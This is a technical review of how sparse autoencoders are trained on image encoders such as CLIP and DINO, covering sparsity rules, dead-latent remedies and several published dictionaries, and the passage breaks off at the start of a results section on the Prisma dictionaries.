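# Training Sparse Autoencoders on Image Encoders: Recipes, Architectures and Open Tools

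## What a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder is and what must be chosen

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into vectors that other programs use to classify, search or describe it. In an SAE trained on such an encoder, many of the directions match recognizable things, such as blond hair, the forehead of an animal or lettering pasted over a photograph. Single units of the encoder are harder to interpret because one unit commonly activates on several unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and the main reason to train an SAE is to get closer to one meaning per unit.

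The idea behind sparse autoencoders began with images. Olshausen and Field learned sparse dictionaries from unlabelled data in 1996, and their approach shaped much later image processing, according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) then used an SAE to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Most of today's training recipe comes from the language-model work that followed, and image researchers adopted it largely unchanged. The comparisons below that rank one method above another therefore usually rely on activations from text, and how far those rankings apply to image encoders is an open question.

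### How an image becomes tokens

Most current image encoders are vision transformers. CLIP's ViT-B/32, for example, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a seven-by-seven grid of squares, each 32 by 32 pixels. A linear map turns the 3,072 colour values of each square into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. The 49 resulting vectors are called patch tokens (some papers write "spatial tokens"). The model also uses a CLS token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any square. Its starting value is learned during training, and over the layers it comes to summarise the whole image.

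The tokens then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Each step computes a vector for every token and adds it to the token's existing vector. The running sum across layers is called the residual stream, and it is the usual place to attach an SAE. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) works on the residual stream because every module reads from it and writes to it, so a dictionary of it can follow information from layer to layer without a separate model of the attention steps. After the last layer, CLIP multiplies only the CLS token by one more matrix to get the image embedding, a single vector for the whole picture. Some SAEs work on that vector instead.

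Three encoders recur in this literature. OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions, training an image encoder and a text encoder together until matching pairs had similar embeddings. Google trained SigLIP on such pairs too, but its training method scores each pair independently, while CLIP's compares each pair with the others in the batch. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without captions, by matching its outputs for different views of the same image.

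Some versions of DINOv2 also have register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2026) describes them as placeholders that give the model room for internal computation. Darcet and colleagues introduced them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) because the vectors of a few patch tokens in large encoders become far longer than the rest. With four registers, the very long vectors appear only among the registers.

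### The equations and what they measure

Let $x$ be the activation of one token, a vector of $d$ numbers. An SAE with $n$ latents computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned centre $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input $x$, multiplies by a matrix with one row per latent, adds a bias for each latent, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The result is $z$, the list of latent activations. Each latent has its own column in the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's atom by its activation and adds these to the centre to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training lowers the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ over many millions of tokens and uses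 no labels.

The ratio $n/d$ is the expansion factor. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 1.

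Papers do not always use these names in the same way. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use L0 for the share of latents that are zero. An L0 of 0.8 for a dictionary of 6,144 latents therefore means that about 1,230 are active, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding that the SAE reconstructs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the squared length of $x$ as the denominator of the FVU, which matches the standard FVU only when the average activation is zero.

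Most papers aim for a low FVU at a low L0, but reaching both does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own atom, yet it would have no structure. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs on the patch tokens of three encoders, with three sparsity methods and three datasets. All 27 combinations explained at least 89% of the variance. A language model then described each latent from captions of image patches and predicted its activations from the description. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some of the low scores may be due to the captions, which lose visual detail, but reconstruction quality alone clearly did not show whether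 a dictionary was useful.

### Four rules for keeping latents few

Without a constraint on $z$, an SAE has no reason to use few latents. The oldest rule in this line of work takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The penalty is the sum of the activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. Unlike a direct count of active latents, it gives a usable gradient, but it penalises large activations as well as numerous ones. Suppose one latent is active, its atom has length 1, and the best reconstruction needs an activation of $a$. Training then chooses the activation $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is too small by a fixed amount, however strongly the feature is present. Rajamanoharan, Conmy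 and colleagues (2024) call this shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao and colleagues tested for it by freezing the decoder and the set of active latents and re-fitting the activation values, which rose on average in ReLU models but not in TopK models.

The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the activations sparser. Halving every activation and doubling every atom halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, practitioners either fix each atom's length at 1 or multiply each activation by its atom's length inside the penalty.

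TopK removes the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero, so the trainer chooses L0 directly and no penalty shrinks the activations that remain. But $k$ is fixed, so a patch of blank sky gets as many latents as a patch with a face in it. Gao and colleagues call this fixed number "likely suboptimal". They also found that TopK dictionaries overfit to their $k$, so reconstruction gets worse if a user keeps many more than $k$ latents after training. Summing the losses for two values of $k$ mostly fixes this, and later work on nested (Matryoshka) training extends the idea.

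BatchTopK, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), loosens the rule by keeping the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so that L0 averages $k$ but varies from token to token. In the paper's language-model test, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. Because whether a latent is active depends on the other tokens in the batch, this selection rule is unsuitable for analysing a single image. After training, the method therefore switches to a fixed threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of a number of batches.

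JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent during training. A ReLU has to do two jobs with one bias. If an encoder score hovers slightly above zero when a feature is absent, the bias must go down to silence it, and that also lowers the activation when the feature is present. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separate the two: scores below the threshold $\theta_i$ become zero, and scores above it pass unchanged. The loss then penalises L0 itself. This loss is flat in $\theta_i$ almost everywhere, since a tiny shift of the threshold usually changes nothing, so ordinary gradients are zero. The expected loss over many tokens is not flat, however, and its derivative is

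$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the atom, $\pi_i$ the encoder score and $p_i$ the density of that score. The first term is what a borderline activation contributes to the reconstruction, and $\lambda$ is what it costs. The threshold settles where the two are equal. In practice the method estimates this derivative from the tokens whose scores fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

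JumpReLU needs no sorting, so each training step takes less compute than with TopK, but the trainer cannot set L0 directly and must sweep $\lambda$ to reach a target value.

The two papers each tend to find that their own rule reconstructs best. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than both on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU but disturbed the model's predictions more at two of the three sparsity levels. The differences among these three rules are small, and there is stronger evidence for switching from L1 to any of them.

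### Dead latents and three remedies

A dead latent is one that never, or almost never, activates. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents in a large dictionary died when they took no steps to prevent it. Dead latents tend to stay dead because a latent that outputs zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its encoder row receives no gradient from the reconstruction error. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found dead latents on CLIP embeddings. At expansion factor 8, their TopK dictionaries had 335 dead latents on the training set at $k = 64$ and 296 at $k = 256$, while their ReLU dictionaries had none.

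Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which re-initialises dead latents at intervals. The trainer first lists the latents that have not activated since some earlier step, then runs a sample of activations through the SAE and notes which ones it reconstructs badly. For each dead latent, the trainer draws one of these badly reconstructed activations, points the atom along it, sets the encoder row to a shortened copy of the same direction, and clears the optimiser's running averages for those weights. The latent now activates on inputs that the rest of the dictionary handles poorly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in a run for their ReLU baselines. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which concerns a model of molecules, uses a gentler schedule that resamples at most 2% of latents every 10 epochs from epoch 20.

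Ghost gradients work at every step instead of at intervals. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) introduced them. After the normal pass, the method computes the error $x - \hat{x}$ and runs a second pass through the dead latents only, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. An exponential is never flat, so even a latent with a very negative score receives a gradient. The method scales the output of the second pass to half the length of the error and computes a loss from the distance between the two. It then scales this loss to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the training loss.

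The history of ghost gradients shows the risk of copying recipes. The Anthropic team, which publishes its notes in the Transformer Circuits Thread, asked readers of the January note to treat its results like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting. A month later Tom Conerly reported there that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that removing the bug made the training loss worse. In April the team wrote that it used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. By then its recipe raised $\lambda$ from zero over the first 5% of steps. Researchers working on images still used ghost gradients, including for the CLIP dictionaries in the example below.

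The third remedy is the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, a simpler relative of ghost gradients. At each step it

1. computes the error of the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$;
2. takes the latents now flagged as dead and keeps the $k_{\text{aux}}$ with the highest encoder scores, typically 512;
3. decodes those alone into a prediction of the error, $\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_{\text{dead}}$;
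4. adds $\alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the loss, with $\alpha$ usually 1/32.

The dead latents are thus trained to reconstruct what the live ones missed, and the small weight keeps the term from distorting the main reconstruction. The term adds about 10% to training compute. Gao and colleagues combined it with initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the direction it writes. With both, 7% of the latents in a dictionary of 16 million were dead.

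Later work has kept the design with small changes. The vision dictionaries of *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* use the weight of 1/32 with 256 dead latents. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also uses 256, treats the error as a fixed target so that the term cannot directly alter the main reconstruction, and reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint. The auxiliary loss can still fail to prevent dead latents at low L0. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), BatchTopK dictionaries and especially Matryoshka ones had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, with or without the auxiliary loss. Many of these latents did activate occasionally, but far too rarely to be useful, which the paper takes as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

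### One dictionary in numbers

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32. The stream's width is 768 and the chosen expansion factor is 64, so each SAE has 768 × 64 = 49,152 latents. The encoder and decoder for one layer each have 768 × 49,152 weights, or about 75 million together.

Each image gives 49 patch tokens and one CLS token, 50 in total. The training set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes, has 1.28 million images, so one pass yields 64 million tokens. At the paper's batch size of 4,096, that is about 15,600 steps. Stored at two bytes per number, the activations of one layer for all these tokens would fill roughly 98 gigabytes. In the TopK version with $k = 64$, each token activates 64 latents, or one in every 768, so the average latent is active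 on about 83,000 tokens per pass.

DINOv2 with registers uses 14-pixel patches, so it divides the same image into 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The CLS token and four registers bring the total to 261 tokens per image and 334 million per pass over the same photographs, more than five times as many. They don't provide five times as much information, because neighbouring patches of an image resemble each other.

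Bussmann and colleagues trained each of their text dictionaries on a billion tokens, about sixteen times as many as the CLIP dictionary gets from one pass over ImageNet. Their dictionaries had at most 24,576 latents, far fewer than the CLIP one. Settings borrowed from text SAEs can also change meaning. A latent is usually considered dead if it has not fired for ten million tokens, which correspond to 200,000 images for CLIP ViT-B/32 and about 38,000 for DINOv2 with registers. If the SAE trains only on CLS tokens, one per image, the same window spans nearly eight passes over ImageNet, and a shorter run could never flag a latent as dead.

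### The choices before training

Training a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder requires choosing which layer to read, which of its tokens to use, which images to train on, how wide to make the dictionary, which sparsity rule to apply, how to normalise the input and how to initialise the weights.

The choice of token largely determines what the latents can describe. A dictionary trained on CLS tokens or image embeddings describes whole pictures, while one trained on patch tokens can also show where in the picture a latent is active. To get a single value per image from patch tokens, a user can take the maximum over patches, as Chiaburu and colleagues do. A dictionary can also be trained on both CLS and patch tokens, but CLS tokens then make up only 2% of the data for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.4% for DINOv2 with registers.

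In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, deeper layers, except for the last two, generally needed more latents or a larger $k$ to bring the FVU down to 0.15. Human raters found latents from early and late layers easier to interpret than those from the middle.

The choice of training images determines which features occur often enough for a latent to form. Joseph and colleagues trained general dictionaries on ImageNet and separate ones for particular tasks on narrower collections, such as photographs of celebrities. A wider dictionary needs more training tokens. For GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so doubling the latents requires about 50% more tokens. There is no agreed value of $n$ or $k$ for vision transformers, and researchers usually sweep over both.

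Normalisation matters, though most papers put it in an appendix. Because the loss is a squared error, a token whose activation vector is ten times as long as its neighbours' can contribute a hundred times as much to the loss. In encoders with high-norm tokens, a few background patches could therefore dominate training. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each activation vector and scale the result to length 1, which gives every token the same weight but discards its length.

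A common default is to initialise the centre $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median of a sample of activations, the atoms as random vectors of length 1, and the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. The random start is one reason two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs address this by tying each atom to weighted averages of real activations.

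## The first CLIP dictionaries and the choice of training images

### Fry's ImageNet dictionary

Hugo Fry trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder in early 2024, as part of the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme. OSU NLP Group's *Package saev*, the documentation of a later training library, lists it as the first public SAE on a vision transformer. Rao and colleagues independently trained one on CLIP at about the same time and used its latents as inputs to image classifiers.

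Fry used CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger model than the ViT-B/32 of the previous section. The model divides an image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and represents each token with 1,024 numbers. Fry trained the SAE on the residual stream at layer 22 of 24, choosing a late layer to get abstract concepts, and used only the CLS token to get latents that described whole images. The SAE had 65,536 latents, an expansion factor of 64. The loss was squared error plus an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.00008, and Fry added ghost gradients.

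The training images came from ImageNet-1k, which gave about a million training examples at one CLS token per image. A researcher who trained SAEs on language models was surprised that so few were enough, since text dictionaries typically train on about a thousand times as many. Training was still slow, and one reader who reran the code with batches of 256 images, twice Fry's batch size, expected the run to take about a week.

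The finished dictionary had an L0 of 26 and an FVU of 0.14. Some of its latents matched quite abstract subjects, such as the First World War, the 1950s, taxidermy, mothers with their young, and animals eating other animals. The latent for Italy activated on a dog photograph whose watermark ended in ".it". Fry also looked at the images that most activated single neurons in CLIP's MLP layers. These neurons were much harder to interpret because each typically combined three or four unrelated subjects.

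The top images for the Italy latent included a surprising number of ambulances, and those for a Harry Potter latent included many bridges. Fry attributed both to the contents of ImageNet. A latent's top images always depend on the collection searched, which may differ from the one used to train the SAE. Fry therefore also generated synthetic images that strongly activate a latent. The image for the tennis latent contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP" (Association of Tennis Professionals). This is better evidence that the latent represents tennis than a grid of ImageNet photographs would be.

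### Dead latents, dogs and a loss that went down

Every latent activated at least once over 524,288 images, so none was dead by the usual count. But the vast majority belonged to a group that activated rarely and on apparently random images. Their encoder rows pointed in nearly the same direction, and Fry concluded that the group represented a single feature. Fry then trained a second dictionary with 16,384 latents, and it had the same problem. One image activated 6,458 of those latents, while the average image activated about 26.

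Fry suspected that ImageNet was too narrow to fill a wide dictionary, because fairly few latents may be enough to reconstruct most of what CLIP computes for 1,000 kinds of object. That is plausible, but Anthropic had already found a similar group of latents in a text dictionary, so the narrow range of images cannot be the only cause.

Dogs were another difficulty. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so more than one image in ten shows a dog. Fry measured each latent's label entropy, which is how evenly its activating images spread over the classes, and found that it was much higher for dog latents than for others. The top images of a dog latent mixed many breeds, which suggested to Fry that the SAE separated breeds poorly.

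A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that ImageNet divides dogs into 118 classes. A latent that activated equally on all of them would have a label entropy of $\log_2 118 \approx 6.9$ bits, out of a maximum of about 10 for 1,000 classes, while a latent for a subject with only one class, such as "lemon", would have an entropy of zero. The "dog" latent therefore looks far less specific than the "lemon" latent, even when both are sound. The dictionary also had at least one latent for a single breed, the Border Terrier.

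The oddest result was that CLIP's training loss fell, from 1.895 to 1.775, when Fry replaced the layer-22 CLS activations with the SAE's reconstructions. This loss is low when the model matches each image in a batch to the right caption, and Fry used captions of the form "A photo of a {label}". The loss should have risen, because the reconstructions lose information.

One reader proposed that the training images were responsible for the lower loss. CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and many directions in its activations may matter for those but not for ImageNet. An SAE trained on ImageNet would drop these directions, which could only help on ImageNet. Fry agreed and added that the SAE's errors may slightly separate similar breeds, which CLIP places close together. If either explanation is right, the improvement should disappear on a broad set of web images, but Fry did not test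 this. Until someone does, the lower loss is a reason to be careful with ImageNet dictionaries, because they may discard information that CLIP uses on other images.

### Daujotas's dictionaries for image generation

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, also started from ImageNet but trained the SAE on the final image embedding. The encoder was ViT-bigG/14, a large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web. Kandinsky 2.2, an image generator, can turn such embeddings back into pictures, so one can test a latent by changing its activation and looking at the new picture. Because the SAE's reconstruction lost some aesthetic detail, Daujotas added the reconstruction error back to the edited embedding before generating the picture.

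The dictionary had 163,840 latents for an embedding of 1,280 numbers, an expansion factor of 128. Daujotas trained it on 1.4 million images without resampling. The FVU was 0.12, but about 105,000 latents did not activate on any image in the dataset. Daujotas thought the SAE might have been trained on too few images for its size. The roughly 58,000 live latents included ones for dog breeds, times of day, emotions and numbers of objects. Daujotas amplified each of 200 randomly sampled latents in a neutral template picture, and a human rater judged that 88% of the results clearly showed the intended change.

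Training on ImageNet can therefore produce latents for separate breeds. Daujotas used a much larger encoder than Fry and a dictionary 2.5 times as wide, and either difference could explain why breeds were easier to find. Many of the latents with the highest activations responded to image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in lighting, which have little to do with object classes.

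Later in 2024 Daujotas trained another dictionary on 5 million LAION-2B images, with 81,920 latents, half as many as before. The share of dead latents fell from 64% to about 26%, but the number of live latents rose only from about 58,000 to 60,620. Halving the width would have produced most of the drop in the dead share even if the images had made no difference. The FVU rose to 0.35. Daujotas attributed this to the greater variety of LAION images, which are harder to compress, though the narrower dictionary may also have contributed.

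### CLIP-Scope

Fry had named a much larger web dataset as the most important next step. *CLIP-Scope*, by Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal, took that step later in 2024 with eight publicly downloadable SAEs. The encoder is again a CLIP ViT-L/14, but trained on LAION-2B instead of OpenAI's data. The SAEs read the residual stream at layers 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 22. Each uses TopK with $k = 32$ and has 65,536 latents, the same width as Fry's. The release lists an expansion factor of 16, but dividing 65,536 latents by the encoder's width of 1,024 gives 64.

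Each SAE was trained on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million LAION images. At 257 tokens per image, that is about one pass over the images. Training used every token from each image, so only one training example in 257 was a CLS token.

| Layer | FVU | Dead latents | Latents active on the CLS token | Sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.09% | 0.1% | – |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.3% | – |
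| 8 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.1% | – |
| 11 | 0.33 | 0 | 4.2% | 73% |
| 14 | 0.31 | 0 | 7.9% | 74% |
| 17 | 0.27 | 0 | 14.8% | 87% |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.008% | 20.4% | 91% |
| 22 | 0.32 | 0 | 15.9% | 86% |

Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal compute explained variance for each token and then average it, which differs slightly from the FVU defined earlier. Almost no latents were dead by the usual 10-million-token criterion.

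The fourth column counts a latent as active only if it activates on the CLS token of at least 10 out of 500,000 images. Even at layer 20, only a fifth of latents do. Most of the others still activate, but mainly on patches. A CLIP-Scope dictionary therefore has far fewer than 65,536 latents usable for describing whole images through the CLS token. At layer 2 it has almost none, probably because the CLS token has gathered little information by then.

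The last column comes from an automated interpretability test. The language model GPT-4o received the top nine images for each of two latents, plus a new image that activated only one of them, and picked the latent it thought matched. Random guessing would score 50%. Layers 2, 5 and 8 had too few active latents for the test.

Based on this evidence, the project's announcement, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends layer 20 as an alternative to the more common layer 22. It also warns that the project had "not demonstrated anything to a high degree of rigor". The test covered 100 latents per layer, so the five-point gap between layers 20 and 22 might not hold for a different sample of latents.

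Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal also plotted the reconstruction error for each patch position during training. Patches near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than central ones throughout. They attribute this to the centre usually holding the main object and so carrying more information. Because each patch has a fixed 32 latents, the extra information increases the error. In the L1 dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues, where the number of active latents can vary, central patches activate more latents instead. Both results probably depend partly on how people take photographs, and the pattern might be weaker for satellite images or tissue samples, which have no main subject in the middle.

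### Narrow collections

A general photograph collection may contain few or no examples of a specialist subject, so an SAE trained on it may form no latents for that subject even if the encoder represents it well. Training on a narrower collection focused on the subject provides more examples, but the resulting dictionary may describe other images badly.

The choice of training images clearly matters in medicine. Fry and other researchers later trained an SAE on chest X-rays, described each latent in words, and assembled radiology reports from the descriptions of the active latents. A dictionary trained on ImageNet would probably not have learned the details that such a report needs.

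*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) used 10,000 photographs of aircraft from 70 families, such as the Boeing 737. Sharma first fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, to classify the aircraft. The network's last stage produces a seven-by-seven grid of vectors with 768 numbers each. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on these vectors for 100 passes, using an L1 penalty.

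The latents were very specific. One activated mostly on the fairings under the wing that cover the flap tracks, another on the struts between the wings of biplanes, and another on the cabin windows of business jets. For three of the eight latents that Sharma studied closely, all 50 top patches came from one aircraft family: the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8. None of the eight was perfectly specific, though. The Boeing 737 latent activated mainly on the rear landing gear but sometimes on the engines.

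This detail cannot be credited to the training images alone, because fine-tuning had already trained the encoder to separate the 70 families. Latents tied to one family may therefore reflect the classifier's task more than the SAE's data. The test set also averaged only about 14 photographs per family, so 50 top patches could come from very few aircraft.

Sharma then tested whether the latents affected the classifier's predictions. Blurring a latent's top patch and the patches around it changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% when a random area of the same size was blurred. Setting the latent to zero everywhere in the image never changed the prediction. The latents therefore identified parts of the image that affected the prediction, but the classifier did not depend on any single latent. Sharma suggests that the evidence for each family is spread over several latents.

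### Does a narrow dictionary work better?

The comparison by Joseph and colleagues comes closest to changing only the training images. They trained SAEs on two narrow collections, CelebA (celebrity portraits) and Waterbirds (bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds), using the same encoder, layers and number of latents as for their ImageNet SAEs.

Both datasets test whether a classifier relies on a misleading cue. In CelebA, CLIP has to identify gender without relying on blond hair. In Waterbirds, it has to tell water birds from land birds regardless of the background. For each SAE, the researchers found the latents that activated more strongly when the cue was present, set them to zero, and measured CLIP's accuracy again. The important score is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and cue where CLIP is least accurate.

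Two rules determined which latents to remove. The strict rule maximized overall and worst-group accuracy together, while the relaxed rule allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4% if worst-group accuracy improved. The table gives the best result from any layer for TopK SAEs with $k = 64$.

| Task and rule | CLIP alone | ImageNet SAE | Narrow SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 81.1% | 80.6% |
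| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 84.4% | 86.1% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 30.8% | 30.2% |

The narrow SAEs had no consistent advantage. The CelebA scores differ by multiples of about 0.56 points, which fits a worst group of 180 images. If so, the strict CelebA results differ by one image and the relaxed ones by three. The strongest evidence for narrow training is under the relaxed rule, where the CelebA SAE did better than the ImageNet one at eight of twelve layers. But the highest scores under this rule, 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, both came from ImageNet SAEs with an L1 penalty. The sparsity rule and layer mattered at least as much as the choice of training images.

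Even in this comparison, the SAEs differed in more than their training images. The ImageNet SAEs made one pass over their images, while the narrow SAEs made two passes over much smaller collections. CelebA has about 200,000 images, so its SAEs saw fewer than a third as many tokens as the ImageNet SAEs. For Waterbirds, the researchers also added rotated, cropped and mirrored copies. A narrow SAE that matches a general one with less data might outperform it with the same amount. Blond hair and water are also common in ordinary photographs, so an ImageNet SAE has many examples to learn from. The comparison doesn't test concepts that ImageNet lacks, where narrow training should help most.

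### What the comparisons mix together

The other dictionaries differ in so many ways that their scores cannot rank the image collections.

| Dictionary | Encoder and activation | Training images | Latents | L0 | FVU | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry | CLIP ViT-L/14, layer 22, CLS token | ImageNet, about 1.3 million | 65,536 | 26 | 0.14 | none, but most are near-copies |
| Daujotas, first | CLIP ViT-bigG/14, image embedding | ImageNet, 1.4 million | 163,840 | – | 0.12 | 64% |
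| Daujotas, second | LAION-trained CLIP, image embedding | LAION-2B, 5 million | 81,920 | about 60 | 0.35 | 26% |
| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | LAION-trained CLIP ViT-L/14, layer 22, all tokens | LAION-2B, 4.5 million | 65,536 | 32 | 0.32 | none |
| Sharma | fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, last stage, all positions | aircraft, about 8,000 | 8,192 | – | 0.002 | – |

Fry's dictionary and CLIP-Scope's layer 22 dictionary share an architecture, a layer and a width, but they differ in several ways that could each account for part of the gap in FVU. The image encoders were trained on different data, one SAE was trained on CLS tokens and the other on all tokens, and the two used different sparsity rules. CLIP-Scope also had roughly a thousand times as many training examples.

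FVU is a poor basis for comparing these dictionaries because each project measured it on its own kind of images. Aircraft photographs resemble each other far more than random web images do, so a low FVU is easier to reach on them. A fair comparison would measure every dictionary on the same images, including some that none of them was trained on.

Image-caption pairs from the web are still a sensible default for a general CLIP dictionary, mainly because they resemble CLIP's own training data. The dataset need not be very large. Zaigrajew and colleagues used CC3M, which has about three million captioned images. ImageNet is convenient and its labels make latents easier to check, but Fry's results show how its class list can distort those checks. LAION plausibly covers rare concepts better, though none of these projects counted them directly.

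The SAEs from *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) offer one way to test more cleanly what the training images contribute. The instructions from OSU NLP Group cover SAEs trained on ImageNet and on iNat2021, a collection of wildlife photographs, for encoders that include CLIP and BioCLIP, a CLIP-style model for biology. Researchers could compare two SAEs on the same CLIP layer, one from each collection. However, the instructions call for choosing the best checkpoint for each combination of encoder and images, so the training settings may differ as well. A clean test would use the same settings and number of tokens for both collections, and would repeat each run from several random starts to show how much two dictionaries differ even when the images are the same.

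## The Prisma dictionaries: tokens, layers and sparsity in CLIP and DINO

Prisma is an open-source project for studying the internals of vision models. Its 2025 suite of dictionaries, all trained on ImageNet-1k, covers every layer of two encoders, CLIP ViT-B/32 and the base version of DINO. Meta trained DINO, like its successor DINOv2, on images without captions. Some dictionaries describe all tokens, others only the CLS token, and others only the patch tokens. Some use a ReLU with an L1 penalty, and others use TopK. The suite includes the general CLIP dictionaries that Joseph and colleagues tested on CelebA and Waterbirds.

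### The recipe and the length of training

DINO is as wide as CLIP ViT-B/32, so all the dictionaries have 49,152 latents. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and training applies ghost gradients to dead latents. The learning rate rises for 200 steps, then falls along a cosine curve. For CLIP, Joseph and colleagues searched over learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1 and L1 coefficients from $10^{-12}$ to 1, and tried TopK with $k$ = 64, 128 and 256. The CLIP weights are an open version trained on DataComp, a large web dataset, not OpenAI's originals.

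The stated training length is one pass over ImageNet. At the batch size of 4,096, that is about 15,600 steps for an all-token dictionary, which is reasonable. A CLS-only dictionary would get only 313 steps, including 200 of warm-up.

The CLS-only dictionaries in fact trained for much longer. The model card for layer 9, titled *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, lists 122,875,904 training images, which is exactly 29,999 batches, or about 96 passes over ImageNet. The layer 11 card, which has the same title, lists 110,178,304 images, or 86 passes. Both runs lasted just under five hours and ended with the learning rate they had started with, although a completed cosine schedule should have lowered it. A five-hour limit on the computing cluster would explain both facts.

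Some all-token dictionaries were also trained for more than one pass over the data. *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla* (Joseph, 2024) lists 10 epochs for a ReLU dictionary at layer 9, and Joseph's card for layer 8 also lists 10. But lowlorenz published a checkpoint in Prisma's format, in *vit-sae-e538d3eb-vit-sae-eval*, whose file name gives 1,300,012 images, or about one pass.

No single figure therefore holds for the whole suite. The CLS-only run at layer 9 used 123 million tokens, about twice as many as one all-token pass (64 million) and a fifth as many as ten (640 million). Any comparison between CLS-only and all-token dictionaries also reflects different amounts of training.

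### Dictionaries for all tokens

Joseph and colleagues give detailed results for ReLU dictionaries trained on the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 5 (Prisma numbers the twelve layers from 0 to 11). The table shows the strongest and weakest penalties. "CLS L0" is the number of latents active on the CLS token alone.

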